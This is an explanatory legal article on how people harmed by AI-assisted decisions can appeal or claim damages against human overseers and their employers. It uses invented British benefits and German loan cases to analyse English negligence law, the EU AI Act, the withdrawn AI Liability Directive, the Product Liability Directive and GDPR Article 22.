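# Appeals and Liability Claims Against the Human Overseers of AI Decisions

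## Appeals and liability claims as checks on human overseers

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that a person, the human overseer, checks, confirms, corrects or stops the decisions of an AI or other automated system. The organisation that uses the system and assigns overseers to it is the deployer. Overseers work in welfare offices, hospitals, content moderation and road transport, and the European Union's AI Act requires oversight of systems it classes as high-risk. When an overseer misses an error, the person affected by the decision (the decision subject) has two main legal routes. They can appeal, which means asking another person or body to reconsider the decision and change it if it was wrong. They can also bring a liability claim, which means demanding compensation from someone whose legal fault caused harm or who is legally responsible for another's fault.

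In an invented case from a British benefits office, a woman with a spinal injury applies for a disability benefit of £400 a month. Software processes her medical letters, records the date of an old scan as the date of her recovery, and recommends refusal. An official with the power to change the recommendation opens the file, looks at the score and confirms the refusal eight seconds later. Nobody corrects the mistake for five months, and by then she owes £600 in interest on a loan she took out to pay her rent.

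She can appeal, and she will probably win because the letters support her. It is much less certain that she can also make the official or his employer pay the £600.

### Why Laux starts from distrust

In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023), Johann Laux argues that a legal order should expect overseers to fail and should plan for it. He finds that overseers may lack the competence for the task and may have the wrong incentives. The article appeared in *AI & Society* while the AI Act was still a draft.

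Much of the worry about competence concerns automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when there is reason to doubt it. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) quotes an older definition from psychology, in which people use the automated output "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". An official with this bias relies on the score instead of reading the file. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) cites an experiment in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5 per cent of the errors they made with AI assistance. The study was small and covered only one injury, and the figure does not carry over to benefits officials. People also err in the opposite direction. Laux describes algorithm aversion, in which people prefer a human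 forecast to an algorithm's even after seeing that the algorithm is more accurate.

Laux also notes, following earlier critics of oversight, that deployers tend to introduce a system because it outperforms people at some task, and then ask people to catch its errors at that same task. Some of those critics doubt that training can solve this problem.

Incentives are a separate problem from competence. A competent overseer may still be bored or have no time to form an independent view, and auditors who want repeat business from a developer have a reason to be lenient. In the invented case, a target of several hundred files a day would explain the eight seconds better than a lack of skill would.

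Laux looks for a remedy in democratic theory, drawing on the sociologist Piotr Sztompka, who argued that democracies earn trust by building distrust into their institutions. Elections, independent courts and divided powers guard against incapable or corrupt office-holders, which makes it less risky for citizens to trust them. Laux condenses Sztompka's list into six principles for human oversight: justification, periodical mandates, collective decisions, limited competence of institutions, justiciability and accountability, and transparency. He addresses them mainly to public bodies, but thinks private deployers could use them too.

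### First-degree and second-degree oversight

How each principle works depends on the overseer's role in the decision. Laux calls oversight first-degree when the human could have changed the initial decision, which he terms counterfactual influence. A doctor who accepts or rejects an AI finding is a first-degree overseer, and so is a judge who consults a risk score before ruling on a defendant. Second-degree overseers, such as auditors and appeal bodies like Meta's Oversight Board, can correct a decision afterwards but have no part in making it.

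The official in the benefits office is a first-degree overseer because there was no refusal until he confirmed it. The label depends on the power to change the outcome, so it applies to him even if he has never used that power. The tribunal that hears the woman's appeal exercises second-degree oversight.

Other writers define oversight more narrowly. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, reports on a 2025 seminar, attended by Laux, that defined oversight as monitoring and intervening in AI-supported tasks, typically while the system is running. In the same report, the lawyer Anne Lauber-Rönsberg lists human examination after a complaint as one of several forms of human involvement, but reads the AI Act's own concept as covering only oversight during use. On that reading, the oversight that the Act requires does not include tribunals. Laux's broader usage has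 an advantage for questions of accountability because it also covers reviewers, who can fail in the same ways as the people they review.

### The principle of justiciability and accountability

A matter is justiciable if it can be decided by a court or similar body. Laux starts from the right that citizens of a liberal democracy ordinarily have to take public and private institutions to court. Critics had objected that the Commission's draft of the AI Act gave individuals no procedure to contest an automated decision or seek redress. Laux's principle of justiciability would fill that gap by letting people who suffer from ineffective oversight hold it to account through complaints to an authority, appeals and possibly liability claims.

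He is firmer about appeals than about liability. He writes that lawmakers "could further consider" liability claims against overseers in sectors that do not yet have them, and notes that doctors already face negligence and malpractice suits. He presents both appeals and liability claims as possible responses to oversight that fails through intent or negligence.

Laux identifies four areas of concern by pairing two weaknesses of human overseers, incompetence and bad incentives, with two degrees of oversight. In this scheme, appeals address both weaknesses in first-degree overseers, while liability can address them at both degrees. Appeals are more limited because they are themselves a form of second-degree oversight, in which a tribunal reviews the official's work but nothing checks the tribunal's. A damages claim could in principle target a careless auditor as easily as a careless official.

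This division is somewhat less clear in real appeal systems. The British social security rules in force in 2002 allowed an appeal to a tribunal, then to a commissioner and then to a court, so a second-degree overseer had overseers too. But the later stages dealt only with points of law, so a tribunal's misreading of the medical evidence could stand if it involved no legal error.

Both tools also require information that the decision subject does not have at first. Laux writes that people will regularly need reasons, and explanations of how the deployer designed and ran its oversight, to tell when, why and how an overseer failed. He therefore makes this principle depend on two of the others, justification and transparency. In the invented case, the woman cannot tell what to dispute from a letter that reads "you do not meet the medical criteria". If the letter names the recovery date behind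 the refusal, she can win her appeal with one page from her doctor. For a damages claim, she would also need to know that software produced the recommendation, that the official spent eight seconds on it, what was on his screen, and how often he and his colleagues overrule the system. Only the deployer has those records, if they exist.

### What each tool gives the decision subject

In an appeal, the tribunal decides whether the woman meets the conditions for the benefit. How the official did his work hardly matters, and she would win even if he had studied the file for an hour and made an honest mistake. When she wins, she receives £2,000 in arrears for five months, and her monthly payments begin. The official may never hear of the result. Other applicants whose letters the software misread stay refused unless they also appeal or the department goes back through its files.

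A liability claim assigns fault for someone's conduct and sets a sum of money for the resulting loss, which could include the £600 of interest. It leaves the refusal in place until another body changes it.

A person can get a decision reversed and still fail in a claim for the losses it caused. In *Murdoch v Department for Work and Pensions* (Mr Justice Walker, 2010), Robert Murdoch's incapacity benefit and income support had stopped in April 2002 because he missed a medical examination. He satisfied the department that the letters about it had gone to the wrong address, and in July it reversed its decision. He did not receive the £7,265.61 arrears of incapacity benefit until March 2003, or the last of the income support until November 2004. By his account, he had meanwhile borrowed £7,260 from an unregulated lender and repaid £67,000. The department gave him £799.34 under a discretionary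 compensation scheme. He sued for negligence, and the High Court upheld the decision to strike out his claim without a trial.

### The four steps of a negligence claim

Negligence is the usual basis for a claim over unintended harm. Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* lists the requirements as a duty of care, a breach of that duty and resulting harm. The last requirement has two separate parts, causation and damage, so a claimant has four things to prove.

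In July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a body that explains how English private law applies to new technology, published a legal statement about AI harms. The statement is useful on breach and causation, but it is less help to the woman in the benefits office because, as the law firm Stevens & Bolton notes, it does not bind the courts and does not cover public authorities' use of AI.

**Duty.** A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to harm a particular person. Doctors owe one to their patients. For benefits officials, the leading English authority is *Jones v Department of Employment*, a Court of Appeal case from the late 1980s that Walker sets out at length. An officer refused Mr Jones unemployment benefit, and Mr Jones won it on appeal, then sued over the original refusal. The court rejected the argument that the officer had a judge's immunity, because his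 work was administrative. The claim still failed because the officer owed Mr Jones no duty of care. The statute made benefit decisions final except on appeal, and a negligence action would have reopened them outside that process.

Two of the judges also stated a wider principle that an official who decides on payments owes no duty of care in private law if those decisions are open to a statutory appeal. Lord Justice Slade thought the appeal was an adequate remedy for practical purposes, though he conceded that it brought no costs, interest or damages for anxiety and distress. He also disliked the idea that people could sue without first appealing. Mr Justice Caulfield could not accept that a single officer should owe a duty to hundreds or thousands of applicants when Parliament had given them a scheme of appeals. The court left one exception, misfeasance in public office, which an official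 commits by knowingly or recklessly acting unlawfully and harming someone.

Later judges have been less sure of the wider principle. In *Rowley*, a 2007 child support case, the Court of Appeal advised caution about it because higher authority suggests that another remedy may not be enough to rule out a duty. In 2004, a High Court judge held that immigration officials did owe a duty to two people who had lost benefits through clerical errors, one of them a wrong stamp in a passport. The officials had made the right decisions but failed to carry them out.

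Walker's reasoning in *Murdoch* makes it difficult for the woman to argue that an eight-second click is also clerical and not a real decision. Murdoch complained about misaddressed letters, a plainly clerical error, and Walker held that any inquiry into what went wrong before a protected decision was bound up with the decision itself. The woman's claim against the official would probably fail at this first step, however careless he was.

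**Breach.** If a court did find a duty, it would then compare the official with a reasonable person doing the same job. According to Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), which applies the statement to medicine, the standard varies with the profession, the task and the situation, and a professional who fails to exercise appropriate oversight of an AI system's output, or who does not understand the tool, risks a finding of negligence. Eight seconds is too short to read a medical letter, so breach looks like the easiest of the four steps to prove on those facts.

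The official can reply, though, that his managers set the pace. Sterz and colleagues hold that an overseer is effective only with the power to change the outcome, sufficient knowledge of the situation, control over their own actions, and fitting intentions. They treat the first three conditions as sufficient for moral responsibility. An official with eight seconds per file has the power but lacks the knowledge, so on their account he probably doesn't deserve the blame. Negligence law is stricter, because it measures conduct against an outside standard. Still, his reply is a reason to consider a claim against the department that allowed him only eight seconds.

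The claimant must also prove that the breach caused the harm. The standard test is whether the harm would have happened "but for" the breach, and she must prove her answer on the balance of probabilities, meaning more likely than not. According to Clyde & Co, the claimant must establish what would probably have happened with reasonable care.

This question is awkward for overseers because a careful overseer might have agreed with the machine anyway. In the invented case, anyone who opens the letters can see the error, so a careful official would probably have caught it. But if the software had produced a low score from patterns in thousands of earlier files, with no single wrong date to find, a careful official might have read everything, found nothing to object to and confirmed the refusal.

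Suppose 100 applicants are wrongly refused in this way, each after a careless check, and careful officials would have overturned 40 of the refusals. If nothing distinguishes the applicants, each has a 40 per cent chance of having lost the benefit through carelessness. That is below the threshold, so all 100 claims fail, even though 40 people did lose the benefit through carelessness. If careful officials would have overturned 60, all 100 claims succeed, including those of the 40 people a careful check would not have helped.

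The more often an AI system is correct, the harder it is for a claimant to win. Relying on its output is more reasonable, which weakens the case on breach, and a careful overseer is more likely to have accepted the rare error, which weakens the case on causation. The taskforce sees no reason in principle why courts could not use a looser test for AI harms, requiring only that the fault materially contributed to the damage. English courts developed that test for injuries that build up from several sources, such as dust inhaled at work, so it does not fit a single refused application well.

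**Damage.** The appeal has already repaid the woman's benefit, so her remaining loss is £600 in loan interest and five months of distress. The interest is purely economic loss, meaning it doesn't result from injury to a person or property, and English courts are slower to find a duty to prevent such loss. Negligence law generally doesn't compensate distress that falls short of psychiatric illness. Even a sound claim might not be worth bringing. In *Rowley*, the court expected many claims, mainly small, that would cost more to fight than most of them were worth.

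### The employer's place in the claim

Claimants seldom want the overseer to pay damages personally. Under vicarious liability, an employer is responsible for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, and Clyde & Co expect this to apply where an employee uses AI negligently. The employer is liable only if a person has committed a wrong, and software is not a legal person, so the claimant must still prove all four steps against the overseer. If the official owed no duty, the department is not vicariously liable.

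Some employers also owe a duty of their own that they cannot delegate. A National Health Service hospital trust owes one to its patients, and is unlikely to escape liability by blaming a defective AI tool.

When the employer pays the damages, the pressure falls on the body that sets the targets and buys the software, which can give overseers more than eight seconds per review. The overseer may feel none of that pressure. Laux hoped that liability would also correct individual overseers' bad incentives, but experiments would have to test whether personal liability makes people check more carefully.

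Five obstacles recur when people try to hold overseers to account:

- The claimant may have no right to sue, because the overseer owed no duty of care or because a statute allows only an appeal.
- An immunity may protect the overseer from damages even where the conduct was unlawful.
- The employer may stand in for the individual, so that the person who failed to check pays nothing.
- Proof may be out of reach, because the deployer holds the records or because nobody can show what a careful check would have changed.
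- The overseer may be too poor to pay, in which case, as Bauer notes from the economic literature, the person's assets set the real limit on liability, whatever the court awards.

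## The EU AI Act and the withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems but has no rules on compensation. The European Commission had proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to cover part of that subject, but withdrew it in 2025. Anyone seeking damages for an overseer's mistake has to rely on other laws, most of them national.

A hypothetical German loan application shows how the rules fit together. In 2028, a man asks a bank for a five-year loan of €20,000 at 6 per cent interest. The bank's new scoring software, supplied by an outside company, confuses him with a man of the same name who has an unpaid debt, and gives him a low score. A loan officer has the power to overrule the score. Her screen shows the debtor's address, which differs from the applicant's, but she does not compare the two and confirms the refusal. He borrows the money elsewhere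 at 9 per cent, which costs him about €1,700 more in interest.

### Duties of the provider, the deployer and the overseer

The Act classes credit scoring of individuals as high-risk, along with the other uses it lists in Annex III, such as recruitment and education. It divides the duties for these systems between the deployer and the provider, which develops a system and markets it under its own name. Here, the software company is the provider and the bank is the deployer.

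Article 14, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people assigned to oversee it must be able to understand its limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. The provider can build oversight measures into the product or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. In the loan case, the software could show the two addresses side by side and let the officer reject the match.

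Article 26 lists the deployer's duties. The bank must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and support them in that work. It must monitor the system, suspend its use if it appears to present a risk, and tell applicants that the system is used in decisions about them. Deployers must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, and banks keep them with the records that financial law already requires.

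The loan officer appears in both articles only as someone others must equip. Neither article obliges her to check anything or gives the applicant a claim against her.

Under Chapter XII of the Act, a provider or deployer that breaches its share of these duties risks a fine of up to €15 million or, for a business, 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. A bank with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €60 million. For small and medium-sized businesses the lower figure is the limit, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, extended that rule to somewhat larger firms. Each member state decides how far its own public authorities can be fined. The applicant does not receive any of the money from fines.

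Some overseers carry these duties personally. The Act defines a deployer as a person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority, other than for private purposes. A self-employed recruiter who screens candidates with a high-risk system is both deployer and overseer, so a regulator could fine her. The loan officer works under the bank's authority, so the bank is the deployer.

The Act has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, that does not apply to credit scoring. The deployer may not act on a match until two qualified people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can lift this requirement for police, migration and border authorities where it would be disproportionate.

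### Whether the bank must use an overseer at all

Article 26 specifies what kind of person should oversee a system, but no provision plainly requires deployers to have the system overseen. *Human oversight of AI systems*, an article in the Polish law firm newsletter In Principle, calls this an essential defect of the Act. On a literal reading, the bank needs a competent officer only if it chooses to have oversight.

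The article rejects the reading that oversight is optional. The bank must follow the provider's instructions for use, and the Act requires those instructions to describe the oversight measures. Some deployers must also assess a system's effects on fundamental rights and describe how they carry out oversight, a requirement that would make little sense if oversight were optional. The recitals, the explanatory statements at the start of an EU law, describe oversight as necessary to reduce risk.

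A court would probably agree, because the literal reading defeats the purpose of the rules. The argument is weakest where a provider has left oversight out of its instructions. But even if the bank must have the scores checked, that duty is the bank's, not the officer's.

### Automation bias in the Act

If the officer trusted the score too much, the cause could be the software, her working conditions or her own habits. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act does not match legal responsibility to these causes. The Act expressly mentions automation bias only in Article 14, among the provider's duties. The provider controls the interface and instructions, but the deployer controls workload, training and much else that makes people over-rely on a machine.

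They propose reading the two articles together, so that a deployer must also make its overseers aware of the bias to the extent that the deployer controls its causes. They expect some providers to assume that a paragraph in the manual would satisfy their own duty. They consider this too little because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. But the article only requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of the bias, and an overseer who is aware of it may still have no time to read the file.

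Proving a breach would be difficult. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that a single decision will rarely show automation bias, because establishing a psychological bias usually takes many observations. Re-enacting the oversight process as an experiment would probably cost too much. They think the practical route is to have an expert review the working conditions, including the time stamps on decisions. The applicant's own file would show only that the officer missed one mismatch. But if the bank's logs showed that the officer had confirmed 400 low scores in a row and spent ten seconds on each, an expert could infer a good deal from them.

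The right decision can also be less clear than in the loan case, where the debt belongs to someone else. Laux and Ruschemeier describe a hiring system whose provider treats results as fair if each group's selection rate is at least 80 per cent of the highest group's. If the system picks three of ten women and four of ten men, the women's rate is 75 per cent of the men's and fails that test. The deployer may still judge the selection fair, and discrimination law does not depend on the provider's threshold. An overseer who let the result stand has therefore not clearly made a mistake.

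A provider can also avoid these duties altogether by deciding for itself that an Annex III system poses no significant risk, for example because it only supports a human assessment. Laux and Ruschemeier object that people may over-rely on a system meant only to support them. The loan software cannot qualify for this exception, because the Act always treats Annex III systems that profile individuals as high-risk.

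### When the duties begin

None of the high-risk duties described so far applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union postponed them a few days beforehand because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Articles 14 and 26 will apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027, and to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028.

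The Act covers a high-risk system that was on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Selling one unit before that date is enough to exempt later units of the same model. If the software company had sold its first copy in November 2027 and left the design unchanged, the bank could have bought the same version in 2028 without taking on the Article 26 duties. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

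The same amendment weakened a general duty on staff training. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff had sufficient understanding of AI. Now they must take measures to support that understanding, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Article 26 still contains the stricter requirement that overseers of high-risk systems be competent.

### Complaints to a market surveillance authority

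Article 85 lets anyone with grounds to think someone has infringed the Act complain to a market surveillance authority, the regulator that enforces the Act. The law firm Steptoe's guide *EU AI Act Decoded* notes that companies as well as individuals can complain, and that the Act gives more limited rights than other EU laws such as the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

For a bank, the authority will normally be the national financial supervisor. The applicant could report that the software confuses people with the same name, or that the bank's officers have no time to check. The authority must take the complaint into account in its supervision. It can investigate, impose a fine or order a dangerous system off the market. These measures could protect other applicants.

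It cannot grant him the loan or award him €1,700. A finding that the bank broke the Act might serve as evidence in a later lawsuit, but the complaint procedure itself does not lead to damages. The reason, according to Recital 170, is that EU and national law already provide effective remedies and the complaint adds to them.

### The right to an explanation

Under Article 86, people can ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of a decision it based on the output of an Annex III system. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on them, and they must believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

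This is the Act's most useful remedy for the applicant. A proper explanation would mention the unpaid debt, and he could then show that it belongs to someone else. BEUC, the European consumer organisation that campaigned for the right, insists in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. Austria's social affairs ministry, the Sozialministerium, says in its manual *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025) that an explanation is often the prerequisite for claiming compensation.

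However, the article does not require the bank to reconsider its decision. It also does not clearly entitle applicants to the records of the officer's check they would need for a negligence claim, and it does not mention damages.

Article 86 also applies only where no other EU law already gives the same right. According to a commentary published by the research programme AlgoSoc, this will probably limit its practical effect, because the GDPR contains an equivalent right for automated decisions. But the GDPR right covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, so Article 86 could matter most where a person formally took the decision, as the loan officer did.

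The right in Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026 because the 2026 amendment did not postpone it. The rules that classify a system as high-risk begin only in December 2027, so it is unclear whether anyone can use the right before then.

The applicant can seek a fresh decision under a different law, the EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, which lets consumers ask a lender to review a credit assessment that involved automated processing. The national rules implementing it were due to apply from 20 November 2026. In a review, the bank would probably notice the confusion and could offer him the loan. The directive does not say that the bank must also reimburse him for the extra interest he has already paid elsewhere.

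### Appeals against notified bodies

The only appeal that the AI Act itself creates is against the decisions of notified bodies, which are organisations that governments authorise to check whether certain products meet EU requirements before sale. In Laux's terms, they are second-degree overseers. Article 44 requires an appeal procedure for their decisions, including those on certificates, and obliges them to give reasons when they suspend, restrict or withdraw a certificate.

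The appeal under Article 44 is most obviously useful to a provider that has lost its certificate. The article does not define who else may appeal. An appeal could correct a notified body's mistake about a system, but it would not change a decision about an individual or lead to an award of damages.

The right to appeal against a notified body's certificate doesn't help someone challenge a loan decision based on scoring software, because the company that makes the software assesses its own product and there is no outside certificate. A recital to the 2026 amendment of the EU AI Act notes that, within Annex III, notified bodies currently deal only with biometric systems.

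After the French company PIP sold breast implants filled with industrial silicone, patients sued TÜV Rheinland, the German notified body that had certified PIP's quality system. In 2017, the EU's Court of Justice held that whether a notified body that neglects its duties is liable to patients depends on national law. AI systems fall under different legislation, but the case shows that a certifier can face a damages claim even where EU law does not itself provide for one.

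### The proposed AI Liability Directive

The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in September 2022. The directive would have made it easier for claimants to obtain evidence and prove causation. They would still have had to show that someone was at fault, and the directive would not have made anyone liable who was not already liable under national law.

The draft directive would have allowed a court to order the provider or deployer (called the "user" in the draft) of a high-risk system to disclose evidence about it. The claimant would first have had to ask the company for the evidence, then give the court enough facts to make the claim plausible. The court would have limited disclosure to what was necessary and proportionate, and protected trade secrets. If a company disobeyed the order, the court would have presumed that it had breached its duty of care unless the company proved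 otherwise.

The draft also contained a presumption of causation. In outline, the claimant had to establish three things:

- The defendant had breached a duty intended to prevent the kind of damage that occurred.
- The breach had probably influenced what the AI system produced or failed to produce.
- That output, or its absence, had caused the damage.

The court would then have presumed that the breach caused the output, unless the defendant disproved it. For users of high-risk systems, the relevant breaches included ignoring the instructions, failing to suspend the system when necessary and feeding it irrelevant data. The presumption would not have applied to a high-risk system if the claimant could reasonably get enough evidence and expertise to prove causation.

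This presumption suits mistakes made before the output. If the bank had entered bad data, the applicant would no longer have had to prove how the data affected the score. An overseer's mistake comes after the output, so the officer's failure to check the score could not have made it wrong. The applicant would have needed a presumption that a careful check would have changed the decision, and the draft did not include one.

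### The gap for human assessments

Recital 15 of the proposal created a larger problem by stating that the directive did not need to cover damage caused by a human assessment followed by a human act or omission, where the AI system had only provided information or advice that the person took into account. The Commission reasoned that the claimant could trace such damage to a person, and that proving causation would be no harder than in a case without AI.

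The loan falls into this gap because the software recommended a refusal and the officer confirmed it. If the bank had let the software refuse applicants automatically, the man could have used the disclosure rules and the presumption. A bank could therefore have made itself harder to sue by adding an officer who confirmed every score without reading the file.

Philipp Hacker, a law professor at the European University Viadrina, criticised the gap in *The European AI Liability Directives* (2023), whose subtitle calls the Commission's approach half-hearted. He also argued that the AI Act and the liability proposals depended on each other, because the Act, as then drafted, gave affected people no individual rights and the proposals had few substantive rules on how to develop and use AI.

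The Commission's reasoning works for the loan, because anyone can compare two addresses and see, without special knowledge of AI, what a careful officer would have done. The reasoning fails when the error lies in a statistical pattern rather than a single wrong fact. The man would then need to know how the score arose and what the officer could see of it. That evidence is as hard to get as it would be if no human were involved, and the exclusion would have denied him the court order that might have produced it.

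Recitals do not bind courts the way articles do, so a court might have read the exclusion narrowly. A claimant would still have had to argue for that reading before getting any help with the evidence.

### The withdrawal in 2025

The Commission announced in its 2025 work programme, on 11 February, that it would withdraw the proposed AI Liability Directive. Its official reason was that it foresaw no agreement between the Parliament and the member states. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, later defended the decision by arguing that a directive would not have produced uniform rules, since each country would have written its own version into national law. Industry groups had argued that the AI Act and new product liability rules already covered the subject.

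Axel Voss, the German conservative who led the Parliament's work on the proposal, accused the Commission of choosing legal uncertainty that would benefit only large technology companies. Consumer organisations also opposed the withdrawal because it left claimants to prove fault and causation without help.

Virkkunen's objection was reasonable, but it concerned only the type of law. Hacker had addressed it in a 2024 study for the European Parliament's research service, which recommended turning the proposal into a regulation on software liability that would apply directly in every EU country. The Commission did not follow that recommendation, and Bauer found in September 2026 that no successor had been proposed.

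The withdrawal probably changed little for the loan applicant, because Recital 15 would have excluded him anyway. It mainly disadvantaged people harmed by AI decisions that took effect without a human assessment.

### The new Product Liability Directive

The other half of the 2022 package, the new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853), was adopted. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. Unlike the withdrawn proposal, it does not require fault, but a claimant must show that a product was defective and that the defect caused the damage.

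The directive expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It also helps claimants with evidence, much as the withdrawn directive would have done. Courts can order a defendant to disclose evidence, and in some circumstances they must presume a defect or a causal link. Bauer notes that one presumption applies when technical complexity would make proof excessively difficult.

Its defendants are the businesses that make and supply products, primarily the manufacturer. Importers, distributors and some others can also be liable, mainly where the manufacturer is outside the EU or the claimant cannot identify it. A bank or hospital that only uses a system cannot be a defendant, but it can count as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies the product. An employee who checks the system's output cannot be a defendant either, because the employee supplies no product.

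Suppose a defective diagnostic system misses a tumour and the hurried radiologist overseeing it accepts the result. The manufacturer remains liable to the patient for the full damage even though the radiologist's mistake contributed to it. Under national law, the manufacturer may be able to recover part of the compensation from the radiologist or the hospital.

The AI Act could also help the patient prove the defect. Under the directive, courts must presume a defect if the product breaks mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the damage in question. If the system's design made effective oversight impossible, the patient could argue that the system breached Article 14 and was therefore defective.

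None of this helps the loan applicant, even against the software company. The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of private data, but not purely economic loss such as the €1,700.

### What German law offers against the bank and its officer

The applicant can try ordinary German tort law, but it offers little against the officer. The Civil Code's general rule on negligence protects life, health, freedom, property and similar rights, and a higher interest bill affects none of these. He could recover purely economic loss if she had harmed him intentionally and in a way that offends common decency, but she was only careless. Another rule allows claims for the breach of a law that protects individuals. Even if a court decided that Article 26 of the AI Act was such a law, the bank has to obey it, not the officer.

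Data protection law gives him a better chance against the bank. The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate, and it entitles people to compensation from the organisation responsible if an infringement causes them loss. The organisation avoids liability only if it proves that it was not responsible in any way. In *GP v juris*, a 2024 case about unwanted advertising, the Court of Justice held that a company cannot meet that test just by blaming someone who works under its authority, so blaming the officer would not be enough for the bank to avoid paying.

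He would still have to prove that the bank processed inaccurate data and that this cost him €1,700. The bank might reply that it was free to refuse him for other reasons. A separate question is whether the officer's brief check would count as real human involvement under Article 22 of the GDPR. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that compliance with the AI Act does not settle this.

### German officials and the state

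Suppose the man had applied to a public authority for a subsidised housing loan, and an official had confirmed the wrong score. German law treats the decision to grant such a loan as an exercise of public power, and different liability rules apply.

Section 839 of the German Civil Code makes officials liable if they intentionally or negligently breach an official duty they owe to a third party. Article 34 of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, then transfers that liability to the state or other public body they work for. The applicant has to sue that body instead of the official. Article 34 applies to anyone who exercises public power, including staff who are not formally civil servants.

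Unlike the British officer in *Jones*, German officials generally owe applicants a duty to decide their cases lawfully and carefully, and the public body's liability covers purely economic loss. The applicant could recover the €1,700 if he proved that the official was negligent and that a careful check would have led to the loan.

Under Section 839, the applicant receives nothing if he deliberately or carelessly failed to use a legal remedy that would have prevented the loss. If he borrowed at 9 per cent the day after the refusal and never objected to the refusal, he would probably lose. German law thus addresses Lord Justice Slade's concern about claimants who skip the appeal, without ruling out every claim. If the official was merely negligent, the applicant must also look first to anyone else from whom he can obtain compensation.

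Judges have much stronger protection. Section 839 allows a claim for a mistake in a judgment only if the breach of duty was a criminal offence. The state could owe damages for the official's original error, but it would owe none for a court that carelessly repeated the error when reviewing the refusal.

Once the public body has paid, it can recover the money from the official only if she acted with intent or gross negligence. Gross negligence is an unusually serious lapse, in which someone ignores what anybody in that position would have seen. If the official overlooked one mismatched address in a file she had otherwise read, that would probably be ordinary negligence, and the public would bear the cost. An official who confirmed hundreds of scores without opening a file would be at greater risk of having to repay the money. But if her managers had set a target that left her no time to open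 the files, the public body would find it hard to blame her for meeting it.

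## Uber and Ola drivers in Amsterdam and the right to human review

The GDPR restricts important decisions that a computer makes without real human involvement. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this restriction to Uber, which had closed four drivers' accounts for suspected fraud. Uber argued that two employees had approved each closure. For three of the drivers, the court found too little evidence that the employees had really reviewed the closures, and ordered Uber to explain the decisions. The court did not reopen the accounts, award lost income or hold any employee responsible.

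### Two conditions and three safeguards

Article 22 of the GDPR prohibits decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have a legal or similarly significant effect on a person. Closing an account that provides a driver's income clearly has such an effect.

Whether a decision is solely automated depends on what the human overseer did. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), a Dutch commentary on the Amsterdam judgments, cites guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities that require human involvement to be more than symbolic and to come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. If an employee approves every recommendation without reading it, the decisions are still solely automated. The same employee would still be a first-degree overseer under Laux's definition.

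The prohibition has three exceptions. An organisation may fully automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, it must offer at least three safeguards:

- The person can obtain human intervention. For a driver, this means that an employee who can reopen the account looks at the case.
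- The person can put their point of view, for example by sending a photograph of the closed road that caused a detour.
- The person can contest the decision.

Where a law authorises the automated decision, that law must contain suitable safeguards of its own.

The safeguards work like an appeal inside the company, so they are a form of second-degree oversight. The company doesn't have to involve anyone independent. The GDPR generally gives it a month to respond, with two more for complex requests.

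Drivers have these rights only if the decision was solely automated. If an employee studied a driver's file and wrongly concluded that he had cheated, Article 22 would not entitle the driver to another review. A driver can therefore have stronger rights when the overseer did nothing than when the overseer made an honest mistake.

### The attempt to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. The new wording listed the situations in which organisations may automate decisions. It also specified that full automation could be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the decision, which would have made it easier for platforms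 to use the contract exception.

A draft compromise that circulated among member states' governments in the Council in early 2026 appeared to drop the change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The package then split in two. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) reports that on 7 May negotiators provisionally agreed on the AI half, which postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties. By June the half containing Article 22 had fallen well behind, and the wording that the Amsterdam court had applied was still in force.

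### The drivers and the fraud software

Lomas (2023) reported in *Drivers in Europe net big data rights win against Uber and Ola* that three of the four drivers worked in the United Kingdom and one in Portugal. They could sue in Amsterdam because Uber's European headquarters are there. The App Drivers & Couriers Union (ADCU) and the campaign group Worker Info Exchange supported them.

Uber had told each driver that it had closed their account for fraud and that the decision was final. Only one of the four messages described what the driver had supposedly done, according to *Uber judgment*, an account of the case by the law firm BDK Advokati.

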